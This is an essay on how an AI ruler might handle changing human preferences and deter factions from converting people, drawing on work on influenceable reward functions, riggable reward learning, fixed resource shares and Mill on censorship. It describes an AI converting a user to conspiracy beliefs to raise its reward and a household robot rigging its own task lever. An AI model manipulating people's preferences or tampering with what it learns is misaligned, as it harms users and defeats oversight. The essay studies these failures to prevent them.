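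Repeated attempts make the temptation worse. Suppose each definition has an independent 50 percent chance of giving a faction what it wants. A faction that can choose among three results has an 87.5 percent chance of success, and with sixteen it is almost certain to succeed. Yudkowsky calls picking the result that suits oneself gerrymandering. He would allow about three attempts, but thinks designers should rethink their whole strategy as soon as the first one fails, and calls those who need more than three incompetent. A Judge who could reject any number of results would have much the same power as designers who could choose among them.

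Arbital suggests giving the veto to the idealized wishes of everyone who contributed to the project, weighted by how much they contributed. This veto could approve or reject the plan but not edit it. If the plan were rejected, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's idealized wishes that would have them ignore everyone else if they had the power. This spreads the veto over more people and idealizes their wishes too, but gives factions a reason to become large contributors. With a single Judge, by contrast, a faction that wanted to stop the AI altogether would have to convert only one person, and ordinary propaganda would be enough because the Judge answers without first being idealized.

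## Letting preferences change without counting every change

An AI ruler could follow people's current preferences instead of trying to work out their ideal ones. Under this dynamic rule, preferences could keep changing, but a change would affect the AI's decisions only if it met certain conditions. The extreme case is a cut-off date, after which no change counts.

There is a good case for having an AI follow people's present wishes. Someone who asks for the plant with the most flowers on a table may mean one particular plant, or whichever plant has the most. These become different requests once somebody adds a plant with twice as many flowers. Similarly, an AI could pursue the particular things people wanted when its designers trained it, or whatever people want when it acts. If people came to care more about animals, only the second kind of AI would respond, and it would also give later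 generations a say.

An AI with fixed aims might even have a reason to keep people's preferences from changing, because people who still share its aims are more likely to help it. It could withhold information that would change their minds. An AI that follows people's present wishes instead has an incentive to make them want things that are easy to provide, but it probably leaves them more room to develop. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that widely used systems built on past values could slow a society's moral change by anchoring people to values that are becoming obsolete.

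These arguments about how an AI treats people don't help with how people treat each other, because an AI that followed every present wish would fully reward citizens for converting others to their own preferences.

### An AI that can change what it is trying to satisfy

Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models such cases mathematically. A reward function scores each thing the AI might do by how much a person wants it. Most models of AI assume that this function never changes, but in this one it can change at every step, and the AI's own actions can change it.

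In their main example, the AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or do nothing, which leaves him in his ordinary state or returns him to it. Ordinary Bob gives a step 10 points if the AI does nothing and −100 if it shows him conspiracy theories. As a conspiracy theorist, he gives a step −100 points if the AI does nothing and 100 if it shows him conspiracy theories.

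Suppose the AI scores each step by what Bob wants at that step. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 30 points. Showing him conspiracies every time loses 100 points at first, while he still objects, and then earns 100 twice, for a total of 100. The AI therefore converts him. Over two steps it would earn 0 by converting him and 20 by doing nothing, so it would leave him alone. Over ten steps it would earn 800 by converting him and 100 by doing nothing.

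Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give the AI. The table shows what each objective leads to when the AI plans at least three steps ahead for Bob, who starts in his ordinary state of mind. It also covers Derek, who longs to be a poet although being one would not make him happy. If the AI pushes him into poetry, he comes to dislike it.

| Objective | Whose wants the AI uses to score its actions | Bob | Derek |
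|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's wants at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person's wants at the end, applied to every step | Converts him | Pushes him, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | The person's wants at the start, applied to every step | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts reward | What the person would have wanted by each step if the AI had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
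| Constrained real-time reward | The person's wants at each step, but the AI may not alter how those wants develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person's present wants, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him |
| Privileged reward | One set of wants that the designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | Every set of wants the person could come to have, all of which must rate the plan at least as highly as doing nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

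Only the constrained objective and ParetoUD leave both men alone, because they make the AI extremely cautious. Under ParetoUD, short for "Pareto-unambiguous desirability", a single step of conspiracies lowers ordinary Bob's score, so the AI may only do nothing for him. The constrained objective allows only inaction in most of the paper's examples. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. They remain fairly optimistic because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

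Having the AI plan less far ahead would protect Bob but would not solve the problem. In another of their examples, clickbait pleases a reader now but makes the reader distrust the AI's recommendations later. An AI that looks only one step ahead serves the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead has a reason to avoid it.

Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, may be the most important example for an AI ruler. An AI trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. Tired Diana gives 10 points to being left alone and −100 to a nudge, while energized Diana gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to a nudge. Bob's scores are the same, so any objective that uses only the scores must treat exercise and conspiracy theories alike. Designers who want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone have to give it information about the two changes beyond the scores.

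Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would usually recommend inaction in practice, and they propose several limits on how an AI may change people. These include that the person must not greatly regret the result later, that the AI must not shift preferences too far or too fast compared with some baseline, and that it must not make people's factual beliefs less accurate. Conspiracist Bob has no regrets, but the AI has given him false beliefs, so the limit on factual error would protect him. Diana could exercise without believing anything false, so that limit need not prevent it. Kanwal and Tran leave open how strict the limits should be and what the baseline is, though they suggest that an AI tutor's influence might be compared with a human tutor's.

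### When the persuader is another citizen

In Carroll and colleagues' model, only the AI tries to influence anyone, so giving it a better objective could remove the motive. But changing the AI's objective would not stop Dev from wanting the forest.

Suppose the AI ruler decides each year for ten years how to use the land, and can switch between housing and forest at no cost. Dev gains 9 points each year the land is forest. He converts Chloe after the fourth year, which gives the forest a majority. If the AI uses people's preferences at each step, as under the real-time and myopic objectives, Dev gains 54 points over the remaining six years. If it uses their final preferences and foresees that he will succeed, it keeps the forest from the first year and Dev gains 90 points.

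The natural shifts and constrained objectives kept the AI from converting Bob, but they don't discourage Dev from converting Chloe. Both compare people's wants with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. Dev would still have taken Chloe walking, so her conversion counts as a natural change and he gains the full 54 points.

Dev gains nothing by changing Chloe's wants if the AI uses people's initial wants, which is the same as setting a cut-off date. Nor does he gain under ParetoUD, because the AI already considers every attitude Chloe could come to have, whichever one she holds now. But the AI could then hardly ever change how it used the land, because some possible version of somebody would object. Under the privileged objective, whether Dev gains depends on whether the designers choose wants he can influence.

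The designers could instead compare what people want with what they would have wanted if no citizen had tried to influence them, but every child grows up under other people's influence. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending their model by treating a whole society as one person whose wants change. This could help researchers study an AI's effect on public opinion, but it would hide which citizens had persuaded which others. Kanwal and Tran expect the problem to be harder when many people influence one another.

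Their speed limit would be easy to adapt. Suppose the support that the AI counts for A can rise by at most one percentage point a year. If a campaign raises A's real support from 48 to 55 percent and keeps it there, the counted figure passes 50 percent in the third year. A's side has to keep its supporters for longer, but it still wins. The limit would delay a moral improvement by just as much.

### Riggable learning and the household robot

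The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong has studied a similar problem, in which an AI can influence what it learns about its own task. His example in *Reward function learning* is a household robot that doesn't yet know whether its owner wants it to cook or to wash. If the task is cooking, the robot earns half a point for each of the two pizzas it cooks, and if the task is washing, it earns half a point for washing away the one splash of mud. It loses a twentieth of a point for each turn it stays active. The robot can reach two levers, one that sets the official task to cooking and one that sets it to washing. Until it uses one, it treats the two tasks as equally likely.

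Doing both jobs takes three turns. It scores 0.85 if the task is cooking and 0.35 if it is washing, for an average of 0.6. The robot could instead cook the pizzas and then go to the cooking lever, which takes four turns. That scores 0.8 if the task is cooking and −0.2 if it is washing, so it is worse than doing both jobs whichever task the owner had in mind. The robot still prefers it, because using the lever makes cooking the official task and guarantees 0.8 instead of an average of 0.6.

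*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable if an agent can push it toward a conclusion the agent prefers. The process is unriggable if the agent's actions cannot change, on average, the conclusion it reaches. In one version of the example, the robot asks a human which task to do, and the first answer is final. If both answers are equally likely whatever the robot does, it cannot push the result toward cooking.

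An uninfluenceable process meets a stricter condition, because what the robot learns depends only on facts it cannot affect, such as what the owner decided before switching it on. Suppose the owner will toss a fair coin whenever the robot asks what to do. The robot cannot change the odds, so the process is unriggable. But its choice of when to ask affects which toss decides the answer, so the process is not uninfluenceable. If the robot could predict the tosses, it would ask just before one that favoured cooking. Armstrong argues in *why unriggable almost implies uninfluenceable* that the two properties nearly coincide, and that processes with only the weaker one tend to become riggable when the agent gains extra information.

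When an AI governs by preference, citizens can change what it tries to do. Dev's walks with Chloe change what the AI learns about the majority's wishes, much as the robot's trip to the lever changes its task. Such efforts can also leave everyone worse off. If two rival factions spend heavily on persuasion and end up with the same odds as before, both have lost what they spent.

A record of what people wanted on a past date is uninfluenceable, provided nobody can tamper with the evidence. A ruler that keeps listening to people has no such guarantee, and Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process humans can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Avoiding this requires settling a great deal beforehand. For example, if an AI is to learn by asking a parent, somebody has to define "asking" and "parent". Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could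 be almost unriggable but easier to specify and correct.

### Five conditions and three changes of mind

A dynamic rule needs a condition for deciding which preference changes count. It could count a change if the person's earlier self endorses it, if the later self does, if both do, if it came about in an acceptable way, or if it has lasted long enough. We can apply these five conditions to three people.

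- **Nadia** has been curious about a religion for years. She asks to study it, listens to its critics as well, and joins.
- **Leo** goes to a free dinner and then moves in with the group that gave it. The group keeps him short of sleep and away from his friends, and within weeks he obeys its leader in everything.
- **Thomas**, the son of a slave owner, grows up thinking that abolitionists are wicked. He happens to hear a man who escaped from slavery describe his life, and comes to oppose it.

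| Condition | Nadia | Leo | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier self endorses the change | Yes | No | No |
| Later self endorses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both endorse it | Yes | No | No |
| It came about acceptably | Yes | No | Yes |
| It has lasted five years | If she stays | If he stays | If he holds to it |

The later self's approval is worth very little alone, because a successful persuader can teach converts to be grateful. Requiring the earlier self's approval protects Leo, but it also stops the AI from counting Thomas's change of mind, because his earlier self would have refused to let anyone turn him into an abolitionist. Leo and Thomas pose the same problem as Bob and Diana. Both would have refused the change beforehand and both approve of it afterward, so the AI can't use any combination of the two endorsements to tell them apart.

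A better test would ask the earlier selves a more general question. Thomas might have agreed that he wanted to know the truth about how slaves lived, even though he would have rejected the conclusion. This also fits Nadia, whose earlier self endorsed studying the religion rather than the religion itself. But Leo might have agreed that he wanted a community that gave his life meaning, so whoever chose how general the question was could often choose the answer.

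Judging a change in preferences by how it came about gives the result most people would want in all three cases. The AI would need a test of acceptable influence, such as whether the group deceived Leo or kept him from hearing other views, and people disagree about those tests. Honest persuaders would also keep their full reward, since Nadia's congregation still gains a supporter and the man who escaped from slavery still gains an ally. The condition therefore changes which methods are rewarded, but people still have an incentive to convert others. That may be the best a ruler can do if it is to respond to good arguments.

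Waiting avoids most of this judgment. It would work well against brief campaigns, whose effects mostly fade. With a two-year wait, a conversion that lasts one year gains the persuader nothing, while one that lasts ten years gains eight years of influence. But if a faction taught a child to love the shrine at age six, she would already have held that preference for twelve years when the AI began to count her at 18. The wait would not reduce the faction's influence, so it would give persuaders more reason to target children.

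How long a change lasts is also weak evidence of whether it was good. Leo could stay in the group for decades. Thomas's opposition would not count for five years, and people would remain enslaved in the meantime. An AI that counted the enslaved people's own preferences would depend much less on converting Thomas, so some of the harm in his case comes from leaving them out rather than from how the ruler treats changes of mind.

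A shorter wait could still be useful if the AI also checked what happened during it. Leo might spend a month away from the group, with his old friends and enough sleep, before the AI counted his new loyalty. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) supports treating different kinds of change differently. An AI can give someone's later answers more weight if they reflect more careful thought, and use methods that are robust to noise if the answers merely fluctuate. But it has to understand why the answers changed before it can choose.

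### Cancelling the persuader's gain

The AI could count a person's new preference in full but make sure the persuader doesn't gain from the change. When Chloe comes to prefer the forest, the AI keeps the forest and takes something from Dev that he values at 9 points, such as money. This leaves him no better off than before, so his only reason to go walking with Chloe is that he enjoys her company.

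This is possible in principle. The earlier result that only a constant rule is conversion-proof applies to rules that look only at what people want. A rule that also looks at who changed whose mind can respond to Chloe and still leave Dev indifferent. To do so, it would need to know at least three things:

- that Dev changed Chloe's mind, and not a book or her own reflection
- what the AI would have done with the land if he hadn't
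- how much he values the difference, by the preferences he had when he persuaded her

Dev has a reason to lie about the last of these. If he convinces the AI that he gains only 1 point from the forest, the AI charges him 1 point and he keeps the other 8. The AI would need a way to learn people's preferences without relying on their reports.

Working out who caused a result is harder when several people take part. Suppose 48 people support A and 52 support B, and a tie leaves B in place. If three persuaders each convert one B supporter, A wins by 51 to 49. A would have lost if any one of the three had failed, so the AI can charge each of them for the victory. If a fourth persuader also wins a convert, A wins by 52 to 48 and would still have won if any one of the four had failed. An AI that charged people only for results that depended on their individual efforts would then charge nobody. Factions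 could avoid the charge by recruiting one more convert than they needed, unless the AI could tell who was acting together and charge them as a group.

People who persuaded no one may also benefit. Ema gains 2 points when the forest beats housing, so she could pay Dev up to 2 points to go walking after all. The AI would have to charge for her gain as well, or detect the payment. Some people might also care more about a cause than about everything they own, so no charge could cancel their gain.

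Even a perfect system of charges would discourage people from spreading the truth. A neighbour who wants the forest has no selfish reason to show Ben the flood records if the AI takes away everything the neighbour gains by it. The AI could make up for this by publishing the records itself, or by paying people for accurate information whichever side it helps. Those payments would not reward moral arguments, because their accuracy is much harder to check. The man who spoke to Thomas would therefore have to speak unpaid, though many people would be willing to do so.

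The charge might be most practical for large organizations, which keep accounts, have assets to lose and have the strongest incentive to convert people. But a faction could gain by getting the AI to blame its rivals for conversions they did not cause.

### Dearnaley's compromise

A condition that works for each change of mind may still fail over centuries. Dearnaley worries that each step could seem like a good idea to the people taking it, yet the steps could together lead to values that nobody today would recognize as human. Genetic engineering and brain implants make this much more likely, because they could give people almost any desire. He compares letting values drift without limit to continuously playing Russian roulette with humanity's future. But if today's designers permanently tie the AI to their own values, they give themselves a veto over everyone who comes later.

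Dearnaley considers having the AI imagine many histories that start just before superintelligence and differ at first in small, random ways. The AI would drop those that end in disaster and aim for a future that people in the rest would, on average, think well of. Across 100 such histories, a campaign that shifted opinion by 10 points in only one would move the average by a tenth of a point, so a faction would gain much less from a lucky success. But a faction that was already powerful when the histories diverged would be powerful in most of them, and would probably use similar methods in each. The AI would also have to predict all those societies, and Dearnaley admits that the idea needs more thought.

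He tentatively proposes that the AI follow people's values at the time, but ignore changes that someone caused by damaging people, for example through addiction, trauma or lies. If people's values gave the AI no reason to prefer one course to another, it would break the tie using evolved human instincts, such as a liking for happy children, kittens and gardens. Genetic changes to people's values would count only if the altered people could survive and compete using only Stone Age technology, and changes made by implants would not count.

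Dearnaley illustrates the genetic criterion with psychopathy, assuming for the sake of argument that it is largely genetic and affects 2 to 4 percent of people. If society edited out the relevant genes, psychopathy could evolve again, so the AI would still have to count what psychopaths would have wanted. He contrasts this with a change that would let people dehumanize only groups that had already dehumanized others. People with this trait could compete successfully with people who lack it, so the change would count, and it might end most wars.

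This condition would prevent a faction from gaining power by engineering children to love the shrine, unless that love would also have helped the children's ancestors survive. But survival is a strange test of whose values matter, since hostility to strangers may have helped people survive too. Dearnaley answers that evolved values deserve moral weight because they reflect what living creatures need.

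The proposal does less about persuasion. The tie-break relies on instincts people evolved, which propaganda cannot change, so nobody could gain by trying to influence it. But the AI uses the tie-break only when people's values leave a choice open, and a three-to-two majority for the forest settles the choice. Ignoring values that came from lies or trauma would remove the reward for some of the worst methods, but Dev would still gain 9 points from his walks.

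## Giving each person a fixed share of resources

Dev gains by converting Chloe because the AI uses her preferences to decide what happens to land that five people share. The AI could instead divide the land into five equal plots and let each person decide what to do with one. Ana, Ben and Chloe would build houses, Dev would keep his trees and Ema would put up a shrine. If Dev then took Chloe walking until she preferred the forest, her plot would become forest, and Ana and Ben would still have their houses.

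A fixed share is an amount of resources that the AI assigns to a person regardless of what anybody wants. Under fixed shares, Chloe's conversion changes only what she does with her own plot. Under proportional division, it might deprive Ana of the plot she hoped to live on. The two systems can still produce the same map, because each convert shifts one plot under both.

People who care only about their own plots are indifferent to what others want, as a conversion-proof rule requires. The outcome still depends on people's preferences, because each plot follows its owner's wishes. Winning a majority also brings no extra benefit. If 48 people support A and 52 support B, the third convert gives A a majority, but A's side gains only one plot, just as it did from the first convert, and its 51 supporters can take nothing from the other 49. These protections last only if a majority can't get the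 AI to redraw the plots. Otherwise, factions would compete for that majority as before.

### Dworkin's auction

Plots of land of equal size may not be equally good, since one may have a view and another may flood every spring. Dworkin's ideal of *equality of resources* addresses this problem. *Equality, Ambition and Insurance* explains that his test of a fair division is that nobody would prefer someone else's bundle of resources to their own. He imagined castaways bidding for an island's resources with equal amounts of money, with the lots divided ever more finely until everything sells and nobody wants to repeat the auction. He then asked how far a market stays fair once people produce and trade things, fall ill or differ in talent, and he separated inequalities that come from choices from those that come from certain kinds of luck.

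An AI ruler could use such an auction to suit people with different tastes. But what each person's money buys depends on what the other bidders want, so even someone who cares only about their own bundle can gain by changing what others want. Suppose ten people with 100 tokens each bid for ten hectares of shore and ten of woodland. Five want only shore and five want only woodland, so everyone gets two hectares. If one shore-lover persuades another to prefer woodland, the four who still want shore get 2.5 hectares each, half a hectare more than before, and the six who want woodland get about 1.7. In a large society, one convert would hardly affect the price, but a campaign that converted a fifth of the shore-lovers would have the same effect as in the group of ten.

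Giving everybody one hectare of each kind would remove this incentive only if people could not swap. If they could, the four shore-lovers would again end up with 2.5 hectares each. The problem mostly disappears when everyone needs the same raw material and one unit is as good as another, as with energy or computing power.

### A universe for each person

*Personal Universes* (Yampolskiy, 2019) proposes giving each person a simulated universe, which a superintelligent AI would keep adjusting to that person's idealized wishes. The AI would never have to merge one person's values with another's. Someone could live as a king or choose constant danger, and could undo actions they regretted. Yampolskiy cites Bostrom's estimate that our galactic supercluster has enough energy for trillions of such universes, which should be enough for eight billion people.

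Yampolskiy calls this arrangement better for everyone except people who want others' universes to suit their occupants less well. That exception is too narrow, because a missionary who wants strangers to worship her god would also be dissatisfied, even though she wishes them well. The AI would also still have to make some collective decisions, such as how to divide energy among the universes and how to protect the machines that run them. If it made those decisions by counting preferences, factions would still have a reason to convert people.

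The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy made a similar proposal in a 2021 discussion with Wei Dai. Kosoy suggested that a reasonable way of combining people's values should guarantee everyone at least a private utopia, as isolated from the others as its owner wished. Groups could share a utopia, and the AI could create other inhabitants.

Kosoy sketched how an AI might arrive at this by bargaining on people's behalf in two rounds. In the first, it sets aside what each person wants for everyone else. If u(x, z) is how much Dev likes having experiences x while other people have experiences z, the AI replaces it with the highest value it could take for any z, keeping x the same. In an earlier example, 7 of Dev's 10 points for the forest came from Ana, Ben and Chloe not getting their houses. The AI now credits him with those 7 points whatever they get, so his disapproval can't affect its choice.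 The outcome of this round becomes the fallback for a second round, which uses people's real preferences. There, Alice and Bob can each agree to drop something from their own utopia that they hardly need and the other finds repugnant.

Dai doubted that isolated utopias would work, because competition for status makes up so much of people's lives. Kosoy thinks most people care little about what happens far away from them and often pretend to care more. How strong the incentive to convert others would be under fixed shares depends heavily on which of them is right. Kosoy may well be right about most people, but missionaries have crossed oceans to change how strangers live, and a small minority who care that much could do a lot of persuading.

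### A million galaxies

Even with fixed shares, people who have external preferences, meaning preferences about how others live, still have an incentive to change what others want. If Dev wants trees to cover as much land as possible, getting Chloe to share this goal would add her whole plot to the land used for trees.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) gives an example of how much such a convert might be worth. In a future society, a million people each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can fill their galaxy with simulations of themselves or with something everyone values, such as flourishing civilizations. Each person values using a galaxy privately a thousand times as much as using it for this shared good, and cares almost nothing for other people's simulations. The table shows how well things go for one owner, Iris, if private use of one galaxy is worth 1 to her.

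| What the owners do | Value to Iris |
|---|---|
| Everyone keeps their galaxy for private use | 1 |
| One other owner gives a galaxy to the shared good | 1.001 |
| A thousand other owners do | 2 |
| Everyone does, including Iris | 1,000 |
| Everyone does except Iris | 1,000.999 |

One convert who gives a whole galaxy to the shared good is therefore worth a thousandth of a galaxy to every other person. Iris would not give up more than that to convert somebody, and she might prefer to leave the work to others. But the other owners together gain almost 1,000 galaxies' worth from a single convert. Someone who could reach many people at once would also have a strong incentive to persuade them. Iris would benefit from spending her entire galaxy on persuasion if it converted more than 1,000 people.

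Such persuasion might be welcome, since everyone already values the shared good to some degree and only the convert gives anything up. By the convert's old preferences, the loss is slightly less than one galaxy, far below what the others gain. Still, Iris does best in the last row, where everyone else becomes generous and she doesn't, so she has a reason to persuade others to be generous without changing her own preferences.

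The incentive is more worrying when people want incompatible things. Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* imagines an auction of space in which most people bid only for the Milky Way and its neighbours. A few people want to fill the distant galaxies with flourishing societies, and a few others want something incompatible, such as leaving them untouched. These two groups divide the distant galaxies in proportion to their numbers.

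Suppose two rival groups care about distant galaxies, and each contains one person in 10,000. In a society of a million, each group has 100 members and gets half of distant space. Converting one rival raises a group's share to 101 out of 200, or 50.5 percent, so a millionth of the population shifts half a percent of distant space. Factions would have good reason to search for the few people who care about distant galaxies and focus on persuading them.

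### Gifts and pledges

Selfish people have no conversion incentive only if they cannot acquire anyone else's share. If owners can give their galaxies away, a selfish person can gain a whole galaxy for private use by persuading someone to hand it over. That is a thousand times what Iris gains when someone gives a galaxy to the shared good, so selfish people would have a much stronger incentive to persuade others than idealists would. A group like the one that took in Leo could have every recruit sign over a galaxy to its leader, and Leo might leave a year later owning nothing.

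People can also promise shares before they have them. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, Kosoy publicly commits that any future superintelligent AI at least partly aligned to Kosoy will fairly compensate any human or AI who helped make outcomes Kosoy favours more likely and who does not already have proportional representation in the AI. Kosoy describes this as part of a general policy of dealing fairly with people, and rewarding help seems reasonable. But factions could use the same method to reward people for spreading propaganda. If 1,000 members of a movement each pledged a tenth of a future galaxy, the movement could offer its campaigners 100 galaxies now, provided that the campaigners trusted the AI to honour the pledges.

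One compromise would let people give away what their share produces each year but never the share itself. Leo would then recover his income as soon as he left the group, so to keep receiving the money, the leader would have to keep him persuaded. Yampolskiy similarly suggests that people who choose to share a universe under common values would keep a right to "divorce". This protects them only if they can leave with the resources they brought. He would also let people visit each other's universes and pick up new values there, which would give persuaders plenty of opportunities.

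### Whether children dilute shares or inherit them

The AI also needs a rule for people born later. It could give every new person an equal share by shrinking everyone else's, or divide each parent's share among that parent's children.

Under the equal-share rule, a group can get more resources by having more children. In the earlier example, group A's couples have twice as many children as others, and the group grows from 10 percent of the population to just over half in seven generations. Its part of all resources would grow by the same proportion. Dr. Evil's trillion copies would likewise receive almost everything. But population growth also shrinks each person's share, which in group A's case would fall to less than a fifth of its original size after seven generations. Selfish people who ignored everyone's beliefs would therefore have a reason to persuade others not to have children.

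Inheritance removes these incentives but can produce great inequality. Each of A's children would start with half of what a parent had, and the one in five who left the group would take their halves with them. A's holdings would fall from 10 to 8 percent of all resources in one generation. By the seventh generation, A would be half the population but own only about 2 percent of resources, and each member would have 1/128 of an original share. An outsider whose ancestors had always had two children per couple would still have a full share, so winning that person over would bring A as much as 128 of its members owned. Inheritance would prevent Dr. Evil from gaining resources by copying himself, because he would have to divide his share among the copies.

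If parents could choose their heirs, they could make a child's inheritance depend on obedience. The AI could prevent this by dividing shares equally among siblings, though that would not settle how parents may raise a child inside a private universe.

Kosoy's proposal gives no separate say to people born after the AI starts. They would depend on what people already alive wanted for them. In the discussion, another participant imagined that 90 percent of people wanted to give later generations a say in ongoing bargaining, while 10 percent would agree only if they kept their own power. Kosoy answered that the 10 percent would keep roughly their tenth of the power forever, and that this seemed acceptable in exchange for their support.

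### What a ban on transfers would cost

The AI could prevent swindles and gifts under pressure by making shares untransferable. Iris would still gain a thousandth of a galaxy from each convert, because converts could use their own galaxies for the shared good without transferring them. The AI could stop this only by forbidding people to use their shares for causes they cared about.

If the AI also refused to enforce agreements about how people used their shares, it would block moral trade, in which people with different values each give something up to achieve more of what they care about. In Forethought's example, one galaxy owner cares about pleasure and another about freedom. Each could adjust their own society a little to suit the other, which could at best double what each achieved. The million owners could all move from 1 to 1,000 by agreeing to fund the shared good, so without an agreement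 they would miss 99.9 percent of what was possible.

The loss would be smaller if future people gave to charity the way people do today. Forethought observes that donors rarely give more when they learn that a charity achieves far more per dollar, as if they had set aside a fixed fraction of their money for good causes. Owners who behaved this way would not give more just because an agreement multiplied the effect of each gift.

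Voluntary agreements may also fail, even if the AI allows them. A contract that needs every signature fails if one person refuses. If it needs only 90 percent of signatures, each person is tempted to let the others sign. Forethought finds that such contracts usually fail in populations of thousands to tens of millions unless the gains are enormous.

People might also change their own preferences to avoid contributing. If Iris stops caring about the shared good before anyone drafts the contract, the organizers will expect her to refuse and leave her out. She then gets 1,000.999 instead of 1,000, measured by her original preferences. If everyone does the same, nobody funds the shared good and they all get 1. The organizers could try to prevent this by committing in advance to include everyone who had ever cared about the good, if they could verify what people used to want. People might then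 rush to change their preferences before the organizers commit.

Forethought therefore favours a government that taxes people and spends the money on shared goods they vote for. In another of its models, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. When each acts alone, they spend none of it on the shared good, and when they coordinate, they spend $99 trillion. But voting brings back the majority threshold. If the AI taxed 40 percent of each galaxy and a majority decided how to use the revenue, the convert who tipped the vote would redirect the equivalent of 400,000 galaxies.

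The AI could instead tax everyone and let each person choose which shared good to support. Converting someone would then redirect only 0.4 of a galaxy. This seems the best compromise between funding shared goods and limiting the incentive to convert people, though the AI would need to define shared goods so that taxpayers couldn't fund monuments to themselves.

### Yudkowsky's one-way objection

Yudkowsky considered having an AI give each person their own wish but rejected it as a starting point. He argued that people who begin with a collective system can later divide everything into individual domains, but people who begin with individual domains can't switch to a collective system, because nobody would have the authority to change the rules that separate them. The designers would therefore have to get those rules exactly right on the first attempt. He called the choice a "one-way hatch"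 and said he would have preferred to start with individuals if the choice had been reversible.

Yudkowsky was especially worried about infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that followed only the infant's own idealized wishes might help it grow into a strange and powerful mind instead. The parents' grief would not count, because the infant's domain would belong to the infant. He allowed that a later civilization might approve of this, but he did not want the designers' choice of system to decide it permanently.

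Owners could still pool their resources voluntarily, so starting with fixed shares would not rule out all cooperation. The objection is strongest for rules that bind everyone, such as who counts as a person. If changing such a rule requires unanimous consent, a single owner can block the change. Even if each of a million owners had an independent 99.999 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that they would all agree would be about 1 in 22,000.

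Starting with a collective system, however, would give factions their strongest reason to convert people while that system was in place. As long as the collective can decide everything, including whether individuals get domains at all, controlling it is worth more than any one person's share. Yudkowsky would have the AI use idealized preferences, which would help only to the extent that idealization removed the effects of propaganda. A majority that gained control might also refuse to give it up, which would make the collective system just as hard to leave.

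The designers could make fixed shares expire after a century unless people voted to renew them. That would let later generations correct mistakes, but factions would know the date of the vote and could spend decades preparing for it.

### Cruelty in a private universe

The owner of a private universe might use it to hurt someone. Yudkowsky feared that selfish voters might let anyone with computing power do whatever they liked with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. Such a rule would not harm those voters, and the victims would not yet exist to vote against it. Fixed shares without limits on their use would also allow this.

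Kosoy's proposal would forbid people from simulating an existing person without that person's consent. An owner could still create low-status people to dominate, which Kosoy admits could be bad but considers much better than human extinction. Yampolskiy suggests that the other inhabitants of a personal universe could be characters with no inner experience. Mistreating them would harm nobody, but the AI would have to identify which characters could feel, and some owners might insist on victims who could.

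An owner could also extort other people by threatening to create suffering minds unless they handed over part of their shares. The threat would work only on people who cared about strangers, so it would give them a reason to care less. If shares couldn't be transferred, the owner would gain less from such threats, but could still demand that others use their galaxies in a particular way.

A better protection would be to give every new mind a right to leave and a share of resources taken from its creator's share. This would also limit how many minds an owner could create. But the AI would need to decide which minds had these rights and what counted as cruelty. If it settled these questions by vote, a faction that thought blasphemy was cruel could gain control over other people's universes by converting enough voters.

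The designers could avoid that by writing the limits in from the start. Yudkowsky refused to write in a whole bill of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. A single ban on creating minds in order to torture them would give the designers far fewer chances to make a mistake. If no later majority could repeal the ban, nobody would gain by persuading people to try.

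## Policing propaganda, and freedom of speech and conscience

Fixed shares leave people free to persuade one another but reduce what they gain by it. An AI ruler could instead go after the persuasion itself, by blocking manipulative messages or punishing the people who send them. Baum includes law enforcement among the ways to counter bad manipulation, and thinks designers should reject the option of doing nothing. Someone who wants the AI to police propaganda has to defend three claims:

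- Manipulation corrupts the preferences on which the AI acts.
- The AI can tell manipulation from other persuasion.
- Stopping manipulation does less damage than allowing it.

The claim about corruption is the easiest to defend. When the false pamphlet about the forester's home converts Ben, the AI keeps the forest because Ben believes in a crime that nobody committed. Baum adds that propaganda and forced "re-education" favour whoever has the most money and political control and the fewest scruples, rather than the best arguments. Ben's new preference is real, unlike a forged ballot, but countries also ban vote buying, even though real voters cast the ballots.

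An AI ruler would probably detect manipulation better than any police force. It could check a claim about floods against the records and notice when a campaign told different groups opposite things. The damage could also be unusually large, because one successful lie might determine how the AI used the land for a century.

### Mill on silencing opinions

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that an opinion the authorities want to suppress may be true or partly true. Even if the opinion is entirely false, he argued, people who never hear anyone challenge the truth come to hold it as a prejudice and forget the reasons for it.

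An essay by C. L. Ten on The Victorian Web separates two of Mill's arguments about error. The first is that people make mistakes, so any authority that suppresses opinions will sometimes suppress true ones. Others will then adjust their beliefs to fit the orthodoxy, and new truths will not emerge. One objection is that governments act on uncertain judgments all the time, so the possibility of a mistake should not stop them from suppressing an opinion they have good grounds to think false and dangerous. Mill's second argument answers that people have good grounds for trusting an opinion only while others are free to attack it, so an authority that silences its critics loses its evidence that it was right.

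The argument that a censor may be mistaken is weaker against an AI that knows far more than its subjects. But an AI that was never wrong about floods could publish the flood records without silencing anyone, and no record could settle whether old trees matter more than houses.

Mill's answer about evidence applies even more strongly to an AI ruler, because the AI uses people's preferences as its evidence about what to do. Censorship, like propaganda, can make that evidence unreliable. If the AI has blocked the case for housing, it can learn little from a majority for the forest about what people would want after hearing both sides.

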